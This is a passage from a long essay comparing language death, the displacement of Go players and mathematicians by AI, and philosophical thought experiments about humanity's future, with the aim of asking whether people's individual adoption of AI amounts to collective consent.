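Mufwene's comparison of two American coasts suggests that friendliness can even speed up the loss of a dialect. Black communities on the coast and islands of South Carolina and Georgia speak Gullah, a creole. White islanders on Ocracoke, in North Carolina, speak a dialect called the Ocracoke brogue. Better-off outsiders, most of them white, have moved to both places. They hardly mix with the Gullah speakers, but on Ocracoke they have befriended and married the islanders. Gullah is still in daily use, although many of its speakers leave to find work, while the brogue is in danger. Two cases prove little, but the mechanism is plausible, since people tend to take on the speech of those they live with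 and like. If something similar holds for AI, the absence of contempt may not slow displacement. People may hand over more of their lives to systems that are pleasant and helpful than to systems they resent.

### A model of language death

Abrams and Strogatz (2003), in *Modelling the dynamics of language death*, put the effect of many individual choices into one equation. Two languages compete, and everyone speaks exactly one of them. Let x be the share of people who use the new language, and let s, a number between 0 and 1, be its status, meaning the social and economic opportunities it offers. The old language then has status 1 − s. Speakers of each language switch to the other at a rate that grows with the other's status and number of speakers:

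dx/dt = c[(1 − x)xᵃs − x(1 − x)ᵃ(1 − s)]

The first term is the rate at which people switch to the new language, and the second is the rate at which they switch back. The constant c sets the overall speed of switching, and the exponent a sets how strongly the number of speakers affects people's choices.

The two flows are equal when (1 − x)xᵃs = x(1 − x)ᵃ(1 − s). Dividing both sides by x(1 − x) and rearranging gives:

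(x/(1 − x))ᵃ⁻¹ = (1 − s)/s

Suppose that s is 0.6 and a is 1.31. The right-hand side is then 0.67, so x/(1 − x) is 0.67 to the power 1/0.31, or about 0.27, and x is about 0.21. If exactly this share of people use the new language, the share stays the same, but any small change in it will grow. At 10 per cent, the flow back to the old language is about a third larger than the flow in, so the new language shrinks despite its higher status. At 30 per cent, the flow in is about 15 per cent larger than the flow back, so the new language grows until the old one dies out.

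The tipping point exists because a is greater than 1, so a small group attracts disproportionately few people for its size. If a were 1, the higher-status language would always replace the other. *Capturing the diversity of multilingual societies* (2021) notes that stable coexistence requires a value below 1.

Abrams and Strogatz tested the equation on endangered languages in 42 regions of Peru, Bolivia, Scotland, Wales, Ireland and Alsace-Lorraine. They used censuses where they could, and reconstructed part of the history of Quechua in Peru from the share of Catholic masses said in the language. The equation's curves fit the declines well. Unexpectedly, the exponent a was roughly the same across cultures, with a mean of 1.31 and a standard deviation of 0.25. In the examples they plotted, which included Gaelic in Sutherland, the shrinking language had a status between 0.26 and 0.46. If a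 is at its mean, the tipping point for the new language is then between 3 and 37 per cent.

The good fit is less impressive than it sounds, because each curve has four adjustable numbers, including the starting share, and a smooth decline is easy to match with four. All the languages were already endangered, so the data could not show whether two languages can coexist. The tipping point also depends heavily on a. With s at 0.6, lowering a by one standard deviation moves the tipping point from 21 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, and raising it by the same amount moves it to 33 per cent. The model also treats status as a single number, which Abrams and Strogatz estimated from the decline itself. That number combines the effects of better wages, shaming at school and the Sutherland evictions, so a good fit is no evidence that people switched freely.

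The assumption that everyone speaks only one language is false in many places. In Galicia, in north-western Spain, most people spoke both Galician and Castilian Spanish. *Interlinguistic similarity and language death dynamics* (Mira and Paredes, 2005) therefore added to the model a bilingual group and a number, k, for how similar the languages are. When k is 0, people who take up a new language always drop the old one, and as k rises, more of them become bilingual instead. In this model, every level of status has a minimum similarity above which a bilingual group survives for good. The Galician data gave a k of 0.80 and a status for Galician of only 0.26, as low as any in the examples Abrams and Strogatz plotted. The period covered by the data included the years after 1939 when Franco's government severely repressed the language.

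By this standard the dialects of Val Camonica had a fair chance of surviving, since they descend from Latin, as Italian does. But similarity to Italian can't do much to preserve a dialect in a village with very few children. When Lederman's wife was in elementary school, the whole class had four.

### Why individual consent may not add up to collective consent

Two villages could have the same attitudes (s = 0.6 and a = 1.31) but start with different shares of people using the new language. In the first, the share is 20 per cent, perhaps because a few families worked abroad, and in the second it is 23 per cent. According to the original model, the first village keeps its dialect and the second loses it. Both results come entirely from voluntary choices, but because the attitudes are the same and the results are opposite, at least one result can't reflect what the villagers as a body wanted.

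The choices also become less free as they accumulate. Someone who switches to Italian early does so in a village where three-quarters of the people still speak dialect. Each switch makes the dialect slightly less useful to everyone else, and the person who switches does not bear that loss. The last speakers can choose only between speaking Italian and talking to almost nobody. Mufwene similarly describes language change as the sum of decisions that people make in one conversation after another. He says they don't foresee the result and regret it when they notice that a language they love is dying, but he gives no figures for how common this regret is.

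Mufwene also asks when such decisions amount to a decision by the whole population. A reasonable test is whether people could see where their choices were leading, could have chosen differently together, and would still have gone ahead. The villagers might have met this test. The model includes only rates of switching, not preferences, so it can't show that anyone would have voted to save the dialect. The old people Lederman met might well have voted for the roads and the jobs even if they had known that the dialect would die out as a result.

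Communities do sometimes make these choices collectively. Abrams and Strogatz mention Quebec, where laws, schooling and advertising raised the status of French and slowed its decline. In their model, a policy that cut the new language's status from 0.6 to 0.4 would raise the tipping point from 21 to 79 per cent of people having switched. If 60 per cent had already switched, the community would drift back to the old language. If 85 per cent had, the policy would come too late unless it kept raising the old language's status. A community that wants to decide collectively may therefore have to do so while the old way still looks healthy.

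Collective choices to protect a language also harm some people. Quebec's 1977 language law sharply limited which children could attend English-language public schools, and it excluded many whose parents wanted English for them. The proud father in Ladefoged's story would hardly have wanted a government to keep his sons out of a Swahili school to save Dahalo.

### Using AI and wanting it to slow down

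More than a billion people now use AI, most of them without being forced to. Yet 64 per cent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI is developing too fast, and only 8 per cent said too slowly. These figures come from *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll published in October 2026 by AP-NORC, a polling centre linked to the Associated Press.

These facts are compatible, and they do not prove that people are caught in a trap. Someone can drive to work and want fewer cars on the road. The people who use AI most may not be the ones who worry about it, and thinking it is moving "too fast" is a much weaker view than wanting it gone. Telling a pollster that one would like things to slow down also requires no sacrifice. The poll is evidence only that use is a poor measure of approval. AI companies that cite their number of users as a sign that the public has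 accepted AI are treating individual consent as if it were collective.

An experiment on social media came closer to measuring the gap between what people choose individually and what they would prefer for everyone. In a 2023 working paper, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues offered American college students money to give up TikTok for four weeks. On average, the students wanted about $59 to leave if everyone else stayed on, but would have paid about $28 to have everyone at their college leave, themselves included.

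Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on AI, and the result could be quite different. A language or a social network is worth little to its only user, but an AI system can translate a letter for someone whose neighbours have never heard of it. Other people's choices about AI put pressure on a person indirectly. A freelance translator who refuses AI has to match the prices of those who use it. If most companies stop hiring beginners, people can't choose to learn a profession from older colleagues, however many would like to. The strength of these effects is unknown, and the 21 per cent from the language model can't be used to estimate it.

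The Galician case offers some hope. People often keep an old way of doing things alongside a new one if they can easily do both, and many now use AI for some tasks and do others themselves. But bilingual people need only someone to talk to in the old language, while a translator who wants to keep working without AI needs someone to pay for it.

### Preferences that adapt

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which people unknowingly form to fit what they can get. If someone is content only because they no longer see better options, their contentment is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

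Lederman expects that the end of needed work will not trouble his children's generation, because they will know how to live without it. But they could adapt and feel untroubled no matter what they had lost. Sahoo worries that AI could reshape the preferences by which people judge it, but this kind of adaptation doesn't require AI to influence anyone. Children who grow up in a valley after its dialect has died have never known the valley with it.

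The older generation is no more neutral about work than the young, who may like idleness because it is all they have. People who grew up when nearly everyone had to work, and when others respected them for it, may have learned to love work because they could not avoid it. Lederman partly admits this when he says that his own culture has made work a central part of who people are.

People who have experienced both options are better judges. Elster suggests that a preference is probably adaptive if it reverses whenever circumstances do, while one formed by trying the alternatives tends to last. Someone who speaks both Galician and Castilian can say what each is good for. Retired people have lived both with and without a job. One commented on Lederman's essay that he watches films, plays video games, looks for no meaning in any of it and is happy. But he had already had a career, and he lives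 in a society that other people's work keeps running.

### Whether the children have lost anything

Nowak, in *Language Loss and Illocutionary Silencing*, argues that every language allows certain speech acts, such as particular ways of joking or showing respect, that people can't perform in any other. When the language dies, its past and present speakers lose the power to perform them, much as the Crow, in Lear's account, could still plant a stick in the ground but could no longer count coups. How many speech acts depend on one language is debatable, since speakers who share a culture can often find a way to do much the same thing in another. But even if Nowak is right, grandchildren who never spoke the dialect haven't lost these speech acts in the ordinary sense, because they never had them.

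They may still have less than they could have had. Parents in Val Camonica who spoke both dialect and Italian could have taught their children both, with little burden on anyone. A child who learned only Italian went without something valuable, even if they never missed it. Crystal, whom Davis quotes, similarly complains that descendants "will not be in any position to choose".

The philosopher Derek Parfit's non-identity problem seems to be an objection to this argument. A change as large as AI displacement would alter who meets whom and when they have children, so most people born afterward would not otherwise have existed and could hardly be worse off because of it. But by the same reasoning, it would be acceptable to leave them a poisoned planet. Most people think it matters how well future lives go, whoever lives them.

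Going without an inherited language may measurably harm at least some peoples. In 2007 Darcy Hallett and colleagues reported that youth suicide was close to zero in the few Indigenous communities in British Columbia where at least half the people could hold a conversation in their own language. Davis cautions that in research of this kind, people who are already doing well may be more eager to study their language. These communities had also lived through conquest and residential schools, so the finding may not apply to a prosperous Alpine valley. But in Greenland, where nearly everyone kept the language, suicide rates were highest in the generations born after the old way of life had ended. Lederman's confidence in the next generation is a guess, though it may be justified.

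A few hundred enthusiasts can revive a lost language such as Cornish by learning it from old texts and talking to each other, without anyone else taking part. The descendants of people displaced by AI could revive handwriting, chess clubs or carpentry in the same way. But they could not by themselves bring back work that other people need, because neighbours need a carpenter only if they have no easier way to get a table.

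## Go players and mathematicians overtaken by AI

Chess players, Go players and mathematicians have come closest so far to living through AI displacement, although AI has surpassed each group in only one activity. People kept playing chess after an IBM computer beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997. A program overtook the best players of Go, an older and more complicated board game, in 2016, and in 2026 AI systems began to settle questions that mathematicians had worked on for generations. Nobody used force against these players and mathematicians or drove them from their homes.

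### Lee Sedol's defeat

Two Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. The game began in China more than 2,500 years ago. By the 17th century, it was one of four accomplishments of an educated East Asian, alongside calligraphy, painting and playing a kind of zither (Kim, 2016, *A new era for go*).

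Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the greatest players in the history of Go, learned the game as an art. In March 2016 he played five games against AlphaGo, a program that Google DeepMind had trained on 30 million moves and on millions of games against itself. Lee and other experts expected him to win all five, according to *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021), but he lost four. In the second game AlphaGo played a move that Google estimated a human would choose about once in 10,000 times. Lee won the fourth game with an equally improbable move.

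At first, Lee Sedol told reporters that AlphaGo had made him realize he must study Go more. But he retired in November 2019, aged 36, after a 24-year career and 50 tournament victories, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol retirement reported worldwide* (2019). CNN (2019) reported him saying that he would not be at the top even if he became the number one player, because "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He attributed his one victory over AlphaGo to a bug in the program. He had also quarrelled with the Korean players' association over its fees, so AI may not have been his only reason for leaving.

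Five years later he told Wakabayashi and Young (2024), in *Defeated by Artificial Intelligence, a legend in the board game Go warns*, that losing to AI had meant, in a sense, that his "entire world was collapsing". Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall* reported an interview in which he explained what he had lost. In the Go he had learned, each player thought alone, then the two met to create a masterpiece together, but learning from AI felt like looking at an answer sheet. He said he would still learn Go if he were born again, but he was no longer sure he would turn professional and thought he might prefer to build AI.

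He was blunter in a 2026 MIT Technology Review feature, which Griffin (2026) reposted as *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*: "My reason for playing Go has vanished." He said he used to inspire fans by advancing the game's techniques.

This is a small-scale version of what Lear describes among the Crow. Lee could still put a stone on the board, but for him the act no longer counted as advancing an art. Unlike the Crow, he could leave for other work. He now designs board games, gives talks, teaches at a university and looks for fields where humans still have an edge. He has become more hopeful about Go and thinks AI might help people play a masterpiece after all.

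### How Go changed

Most Go professionals kept playing, and their play improved. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The study rated each move with KataGo, a free program stronger than AlphaGo, by comparing the player's chance of winning after the move with the chance after the program's own choice. The quality of human play had hardly changed in 66 years, but it began to rise after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017.

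Players also started to try moves with no precedent in the records, and to try them earlier in the game. Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reports that these new moves were on average worse than familiar ones before AlphaGo and better afterwards.

Choi and colleagues looked more closely at the years from 2015 to 2019. Before professionals had a strong program to study with, their average move gave them a chance of winning 2.47 percentage points lower than the program's best move. After the first such program became publicly available in February 2017, the gap shrank by about 0.76 points, or 30 per cent, and younger players improved most.

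Both studies used AI to grade people who were learning from AI, so anyone who copied the programs would score well. Because the programs win, their grades are a fair test of how strong the moves were, but they don't measure whether the games were more beautiful or more personal.

Many players think their games have become less original. The first 50 moves used to be where a professional showed a personal style, and Lee was famous for provoking chaos. Now players memorize the openings that AI recommends. Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said in 2021 that the endless repetition was painful to watch. His complaint is compatible with the finding about new moves, because a whole profession can adopt the same new openings. Shin and colleagues compared each game with everything played before it, while Ke was comparing it with other games of the same period.

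Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, studies with KataGo for most of his waking hours before a match. A 2022 study by the Korean league found that 37.5 per cent of his moves matched the program's choices, compared with an average of 28.5 per cent for all players. Part of this gap would exist without imitation, because the strongest human would agree with a stronger player more often than weaker humans do. But Shin says he has to follow the program's directions to some extent. He often doesn't know why a move it recommends is better. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go, says that even top players have not worked out the general principles behind its choices.

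The programs have also made it easier for women to get serious training. For decades, this meant studying and playing with the best men, whose circles were difficult for women to enter. Now women can train against a program stronger than any of those men. In 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament, where she lost to Shin Jin-seo. In 2024 Kim Chae-young won the Korean league's playoffs as the only woman taking part. She had to abandon much of what her father, also a professional, had taught her. But by checking men's games with AI, she discovered that players who had seemed invincible made mistakes.

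The openings are a loss for some fans and for players like Lee, but it is hard to argue that Go was better off when women had such poor access to its best teachers. Yir Yoront women who received steel axes similarly became less dependent on the men who had controlled the stone ones.

### Why people still watch

It is harder to say whether more people play Go now than before. Kim mentions a claim from 2016 that 5 to 10 per cent of South Koreans, many of them retired, played regularly. Lee (2024) says in *8 years later* that the game became even more popular in Korea after the match, but he wrote this for the website of Google, which owns AlphaGo.

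Chess offers better evidence because its players have had longer to adjust. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, a quarter of a century after Kasparov's defeat. The pandemic and a television series had helped, and many accounts are surely inactive, but the game has plainly survived. Kasparov says that AI has not hurt it, and Magnus Carlsen, the strongest player of recent times, has called one chess program his hero, according to The Decoder's *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling with AI*. Top-level chess has become somewhat less interesting, though. One reader of Lederman's essay complained that computers have made world championship matches largely a matter of technical preparation. Partly for that reason, some players have taken up a variant that shuffles the starting position, which makes memorized openings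 useless.

Hardly anyone wants to watch two Go programs play each other. The Korean commentator Park Jeong-sang says these games are too complex to follow and too flawless to be exciting. Fans like mistakes, comebacks and a sense of who the players are.

They also enjoy seeing a human take on a program they know is superhuman. In the summer of 2026, two wealthy fans sponsored a three-game match between Shin Jin-seo and KataGo, which Lantz discusses in *go lives* with Nate Morse, an American Go teacher. Shin placed two stones before the program's first move, an advantage of about 18 points. Professionals with the same head start against FineArt, another strong program, lose about nine games in ten. Shin lost the first game and won the other two, the last by 11.5 points. The sponsors had left some of KataGo's features for handicap games switched off, and they plan to make it stronger each year.

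It was already clear before this match which player was stronger. The two-stone handicap meant that either player could win a contest that would otherwise have been hopeless for the weaker one. Mathematicians have no equivalent, because no handicap can give them a chance to be first to prove a theorem that AI has already proved.

### Mathematics in 2026

In February 2026 Martin Hairer, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, still called mathematics "quite 'safe'". Computational Complexity (2026), a blog by computer scientists, agreed but warned that this could change quickly. Howlett's *The summer AI ate math* reports that in July Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing idea in algebra, with an equation short enough for a tweet. In September AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, the first of the million-dollar Millennium Prize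 problems to be solved in 20 years. In October OpenAI released more than 700 papers on other open problems. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. The proof took about six weeks, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). A month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would prove it around 2050.

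Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed their peers about AI in mathematics from 17 September to 8 October. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* reports answers from 268 people at nearly 60 institutions. About 85 per cent were graduate students and the rest had postdoctoral jobs, the short-term research posts that usually follow a doctorate. Nearly everyone answered before OpenAI's October release, and nobody knew that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was coming.

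Almost 70 per cent of respondents said that the probability of their staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that only 9 per cent thought it had risen, and that AI had left 77 per cent less motivated to do research and 10 per cent more motivated. It also reports that 86 respondents would be very unhappy if AI solved a problem they had worked on, and 6 would be very happy.

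Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check. They distributed it through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, so people with strong feelings were probably more likely to answer. The 70 per cent would also include someone whose chance of staying had slipped from 90 to 85 per cent, as well as someone about to quit. But the margin on motivation is too wide to be entirely due to the method, at least among the kind of people who answered.

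### Jobs and meaning

Much of the pessimism is about jobs. Romero reports that 76 per cent of respondents expected AI to make it harder to get a permanent post. One imagined an administrator choosing between a postdoctoral grant of 40,000 a year and 2,000 worth of AI use for a professor. Losing a career would be bad for these people even if mathematics meant nothing to them. *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?*, an essay from Washington University in St. Louis, separates the threat to mathematicians' careers from the threat to the purpose of mathematics.

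One of the survey's questions comes close to isolating the second threat. Respondents imagined that their main creative task had become "proof digestion", the work needed to get from a computer's confirmation that a proof is correct to the community's understanding of it. Mathematicians would give talks, write survey articles and improve textbooks. DeepTech reports that more than half said they would no longer want a career in mathematics. Unemployment can't be the whole explanation, because careers in mathematics still exist in this scenario, though some respondents doubted that anyone would pay for such work.

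The answer is surprising because the same people most often named deep understanding and beauty as what they liked about mathematics, with solving problems third. Digesting proofs should give them plenty of understanding. One respondent explained why it might not by comparing an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. You can walk across it and check every plank, but you have never touched the rock of the valley below and don't know why the bridge had to be there. On this view, understanding comes from the dead ends mathematicians meet while searching for a proof.

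Others miss the search itself. One had used AI to answer several research questions and was excited to see the solutions, but felt "depleted" of the reward that comes from struggling with a problem. Another had co-written papers around proofs that AI found. The papers helped this person's career but were not a source of pride.

Several respondents described the same trap that speakers of the Val Camonica dialects fell into. One would prefer never to use AI in mathematics and would gladly follow rules against it if the whole field adopted them, but without such rules felt pressure to use it because competitors did. According to Romero, 55 per cent of people who used AI for research disliked doing so and 31 per cent liked it. Many of them have therefore individually accepted something they might well vote against.

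This evidence does not measure despair. One respondent said the worries were affecting their mental health, but the survey had no questions about depression or suicidal thoughts. Society also needs many other things from these people, and some were considering applied mathematics or AI safety research. They might not have such alternatives if AI overtook most professions at once.

### Mourners and enthusiasts

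The saddest statements are mostly anonymous. Dora Woodruff told Scientific American, as quoted by DeepTech, that a young colleague had said, "I feel useless." An Italian who had worked alone on the Riemann hypothesis for nearly 12 years rushed out an unfinished manuscript when news of the proof came.

Well-known mathematicians have voiced a more public-spirited alarm. At the field's main congress in July, Tao spoke of "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices" and told his audience to ask why they do mathematics at all. In September he and more than 20 other Fields medallists signed a declaration in which they warned AI companies not to treat unsolved problems as mere tests for their products. Over 7,200 mathematicians added their names within days. The companies had not asked for the profession's consent, and some signatories had spent years on these problems.

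Other mathematicians are delighted. Shing-Tung Yau, also a Fields medallist, called the Riemann proof a good omen and the start of a new era. He expects mathematics to become more like physics, with machines often supplying the answer first and people working backwards to the reasons and deciding what to ask next. He thinks human taste in problems will be the hardest ability to replace.

Pavel Etingof of MIT changed his emphasis within a few months. In May, he wrote a guide for students, *Use of AI in mathematical research* (Etingof, 2026), in which he called discovery the most enjoyable part of mathematics and asked why anyone would hand that pleasure to "a soulless chatbot". He compared doing so to putting a restaurant meal through a chewing machine and swallowing the result. By October, in *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) called this a particularly exciting time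 to be a mathematician. They expect the end of the "ownership culture", in which a theorem belongs to whoever proved it first and careers depend on lists of papers. Departments could instead hire people for their talks, their mentoring and how well they think aloud. Some of the students surveyed would agree. One was relieved that AI might end the pressure to publish constantly, which was already producing plenty of bad papers before AI.

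Several respondents complained that tenured professors who praise human understanding find it easier to welcome the end of ownership because they already have permanent jobs. This doesn't show that the professors are wrong about what mathematics could become. One respondent with no great reputation to protect was as calm as any of them. This respondent wants to understand mathematics and thinks it inconsistent to call the subject beautiful and then quit because AI is better at it.

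### Why a proof differs from a game

A Go player wants to win by playing stones in turn under the rules. A stronger program elsewhere does not win that game for them, and they can play another tomorrow. A theorem is different because people also want to know whether it is true, and may want to use it. Once AI has proved it, nobody else can be the first to do so, and fewer questions may remain that people care about and can hope to answer. Uncertainty does damage even before AI proves a theorem, because respondents had dropped projects that AI might finish first, and some no longer dared to mention open problems at the end of a paper.

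Fans and sponsors pay Go professionals because they want to see people play, while universities and taxpayers support mathematicians partly for their results, which are just as useful to an engineer when they come from a machine. Etingof and Gerovitch list four functions of mathematics: to discover truths, to be part of human culture, to provide tools, and to train people's minds. AI could take over most of the work of discovering truths and providing tools. Etingof and Gerovitch argue that mathematics can't be part of human culture without human mathematicians, and they expect continued demand for human teachers. These are good reasons to keep mathematicians, but perhaps fewer of them, or for different work.

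Lee's case blurs this distinction. He wanted to win, but he also wanted to discover how Go should be played, and such discoveries are results in much the same sense as theorems. AI took away his chance to make them. Shin Jin-seo seems content with what remains, and says he can play a kind of Go "that tells a story that only a human can". Players who loved Go for discovery lost much more than those who loved it as a contest between people, who kept most of what they had. Many mathematicians are in Lee's position because their field was mostly about discovery.

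### Does it matter who gets there first?

Lederman grew up believing that the prize goes to whoever is first. His example is Robert Falcon Scott, who reached the South Pole in January 1912, a month after Roald Amundsen, and was devastated to find Amundsen's flag. If discovery is valuable in itself and machines make all the discoveries, human life suffers an irreparable loss.

He has come to reject this argument. If it turned out that aliens had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think that Fleming's life had gone any worse, because he still saved all those people. Lederman concludes that what matters about a discovery is what it brings about, whether that is the discoverer's joy, the understanding itself, or the solution to a practical problem.

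The example counts against the value of being first, but the aliens had kept penicillin to themselves, so Fleming's patients still needed him. His life would have been less important if every pharmacy had already stocked penicillin. A mathematician who rediscovers a proof that AI has already published can have the joy and the understanding, but nobody needed her to do it. People who say they hate to be beaten by AI may therefore care less about being first than about whether their work makes any difference.

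Lederman thinks understanding can be good in its own right even when something else understood first, and that later generations may prize it as a kind of sport, just as people kept doing the high jump after aeroplanes were invented. This doesn't console him much, because he trained to produce knowledge, not just to acquire it. He sympathizes with Lee, though he suspects they are both "out of date models".

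### Losing touch with shared projects

Lederman's deeper fear is of losing his sense of belonging to humanity's joint efforts to gain knowledge, make art and improve the world. He says he works in a backwater of philosophy and can't follow everything that the best people in other fields do, but he understands enough to feel that he has a small part in those efforts. If AI systems took them far beyond human understanding, the systems' work would be as alien to him as ours is to a cockroach, a comparison he takes from the writer Douglas Hofstadter.

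Mathematicians had some experience of this with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. For a while, mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true, but hardly any of them could have explained why. Mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere almost immediately began writing a guide for human readers.

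Very few people could follow the hardest proofs even before AI. But the respondent who wrote about the bridge said that mathematicians could usually find someone who had worked through the proof, and that understanding spread through the community in this way. Paul Seidel, another MIT mathematician, says in a remark included in Etingof's guide that calling a problem solved has always meant that the community understands the solution, or at least has an accessible way to reach it. By that standard, a proof that nobody understands is unfinished, and people still have work to do.

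It isn't clear how much a person needs to understand to feel they belong. Many people felt part of the Moon landing without knowing any orbital mechanics, perhaps because other humans had done it. If that is the main reason, people could feel no part in AI's achievements, however well they are explained. If understanding matters more, good teachers could keep many people involved, and AI might be a good teacher itself. Some respondents already found that it helped them get through difficult papers faster.

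### Obstacles that people choose

The Canadian philosopher Bernard Suits thought people could live well even if there was nothing they had to do. He defined playing a game as a "voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could put the ball in the hole by hand but agrees to use a club, because otherwise there would be no golf. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Suits imagines a utopia in which machines meet every need. A man there who wants to do science can still do it, although computers already hold all the answers, just as people do crosswords without looking up the solution.

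Lederman accepts the idea but prefers to call such activities artificial projects, since they include polar expeditions and learning a piece on the piano. He thinks they could become people's main source of purpose in a world where work isn't needed. A reader, Jason Polak, objected that this is a sheltered, academic view, and that most people can't find real meaning unless they accomplish something that matters beyond a game. Lederman replied that academics are if anything worse than other people at finding meaning this way, because they are so attached to their jobs. Lederman climbs rocks, though not very well, and considers it part of who he is.

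Neither of them offers evidence about most people. Suits expressed his own doubt through the Grasshopper, who says that many people might not think life worth living if they came to believe they were doing nothing useful. The survey suggests he was right to worry, at least about young mathematicians. But they went into the subject expecting to add to human knowledge, and people who grew up with mathematics as a pastime might feel differently.

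Treating mathematics as a game is also difficult in practice, because a game works only if the players stick to the rules. One respondent described a research group that had agreed to work on a problem in the traditional way, with little AI and none for generating ideas. A student visiting from another university heard about it, gave the problem to an AI system, and sent the head of the group a proof. The group had in effect been playing a game in Suits's sense, and the student gave away the answer. Go tournaments can forbid players to consult a program, and the fans want them to, but mathematicians have nobody to enforce such a rule, and employers who need a result have no reason to want it enforced.

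### Feeling inferior without being despised

Nobody treated Lee with contempt. People sent him messages of support during the match, which he says gave him great strength. Yet he felt afterwards that he could never again be the best. AI can therefore make people feel inferior without the contempt that Fanon described.

The standard was also a fair one, unlike whiteness in Fanon's account. Lee measured himself by how well he played Go, which he had always cared about, and AlphaGo played it better. This may hurt more in one way, because he couldn't dismiss the result as prejudice. But AlphaGo surpassed him only at Go, and he kept his vote, his fame and the respect of other players.

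Amodei's observation that most people are not the best at anything fits Lee fairly well, since he had been at the top and lost that place, but it doesn't fit the students. Few of them can have expected to be the best mathematician in the world, yet most had lost motivation. They had hoped to be of some use, a much more common ambition, and AI threatens that as well.

People can be worse than a machine without feeling humiliated. Shin Jin-seo says AI keeps him from becoming arrogant and gives him a reason to improve. For Kim Chae-young, AI "broke the psychological barrier" because it was equally hard on the men she had looked up to. When everyone falls short of the same standard, the differences between people can matter less. In this respect, a loss shared by everyone could be gentler than what colonized peoples went through.

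Much depends on how people treat each other once AI is better than they are. There is already a little contempt in mathematics, all of it from people. Several professors gave one survey respondent AI-generated proofs to check. They meant no harm, but the respondent found it insulting to go from collaborator to "machine checker". When other students took a question to their adviser, the adviser told them to ask AI. Some respondents also reported open hostility towards mathematicians who avoid AI, and one enthusiast dismissed the Fields medallists' declaration as a Luddite joke.

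## Imagined endings that everyone shares

A mathematician whom AI has overtaken can still move into other work, and lives among people whose jobs AI has barely touched. The Crow, the Greenlanders and the Yir Yoront also had other societies around them, for better and worse. There is no historical case of people losing their way of life in every human society at once. The nearest substitute is a pair of thought experiments about the end of humanity. Economists have also studied a smaller, real shared loss by measuring how much it hurts to be out of work when many other people are too.

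### Scheffler's two scenarios

In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) asked an audience at Berkeley to imagine that they would live normal lifespans, but that an asteroid would destroy the earth thirty days after their deaths. Scheffler doesn't believe that people survive their own deaths, and by "afterlife" he means the lives that others go on living after one dies. His lectures appeared in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), with replies by other philosophers.

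Scheffler thinks few people would be indifferent to the asteroid just because they would not live to see it. Many of their projects would lose their appeal. Cancer researchers know that a cure may be decades away and would mostly help people in the future, so the asteroid would remove much of their reason to continue. The same goes for people who reform institutions or keep a tradition alive. People would probably be less keen to have children. Scheffler is less sure about novelists and historians, but they write for readers, who would soon be gone.

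Some of the horror comes from the violent deaths of friends and family. Scheffler removes those deaths in a second scenario, borrowed from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which no woman has given birth for more than 25 years. Everyone can live to old age, but nobody will come after them. James's characters lose interest even in pleasures that have nothing to do with the future. The government opens pornography shops to revive interest in sex, and people dote on dolls and pets. Scheffler does not insist on the details, but he finds it plausible that such a world would be full of "apathy, anomie, and despair".

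One might think people would despair only because the last generation would have nobody to look after it. Scheffler therefore supposes that robots could do so, and finds it incredible that people would then face the end of humanity as calmly as they face their own deaths. (He had thought of these robots as pure science fiction until he came across news reports about them.)

Scheffler notes that everyone now alive will die, but world leaders don't treat this as a crisis, and people who know it still write books and look for cures. He argues that people would lose confidence in much of what they do if no one else were going to be born. He concludes that, in this one respect, the existence of strangers after us matters more to us than our own survival.

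He also argues that belief in a future is not enough. If people in the infertile world could take a drug that made them believe, falsely, that children were on the way, Scheffler expects most of them would think it a much worse remedy than actual children, because their work would only seem to matter. They apparently assume that the value of their work depends on there really being a future, though he admits they could be wrong. Even without a future, he thinks, relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever, and friendship would probably still matter a good deal, although friends often depend on having other things they both care about.

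### Wolf, Frankfurt and Kolodny

Susan Wolf agrees that the news would be a shock but sees no good reason why people should not eventually "snap out of it", according to a review of *Death and the Afterlife* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. They could still make beautiful things, learn, and help each other. Many artists and scholars hope only to contribute something to their own generation anyway.

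Wolf and Scheffler both discuss a scene in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* in which nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe will one day break apart. The scene is funny because the end is billions of years away. But if homework has a point even though the universe will end, it is hard to explain why an end in eighty years would make it pointless. Scheffler suggests that people can't take in such long periods of time. In a later response to his critics in *Death and the Afterlife* (quoted in Lerner 2015), he admits that he has no solution.

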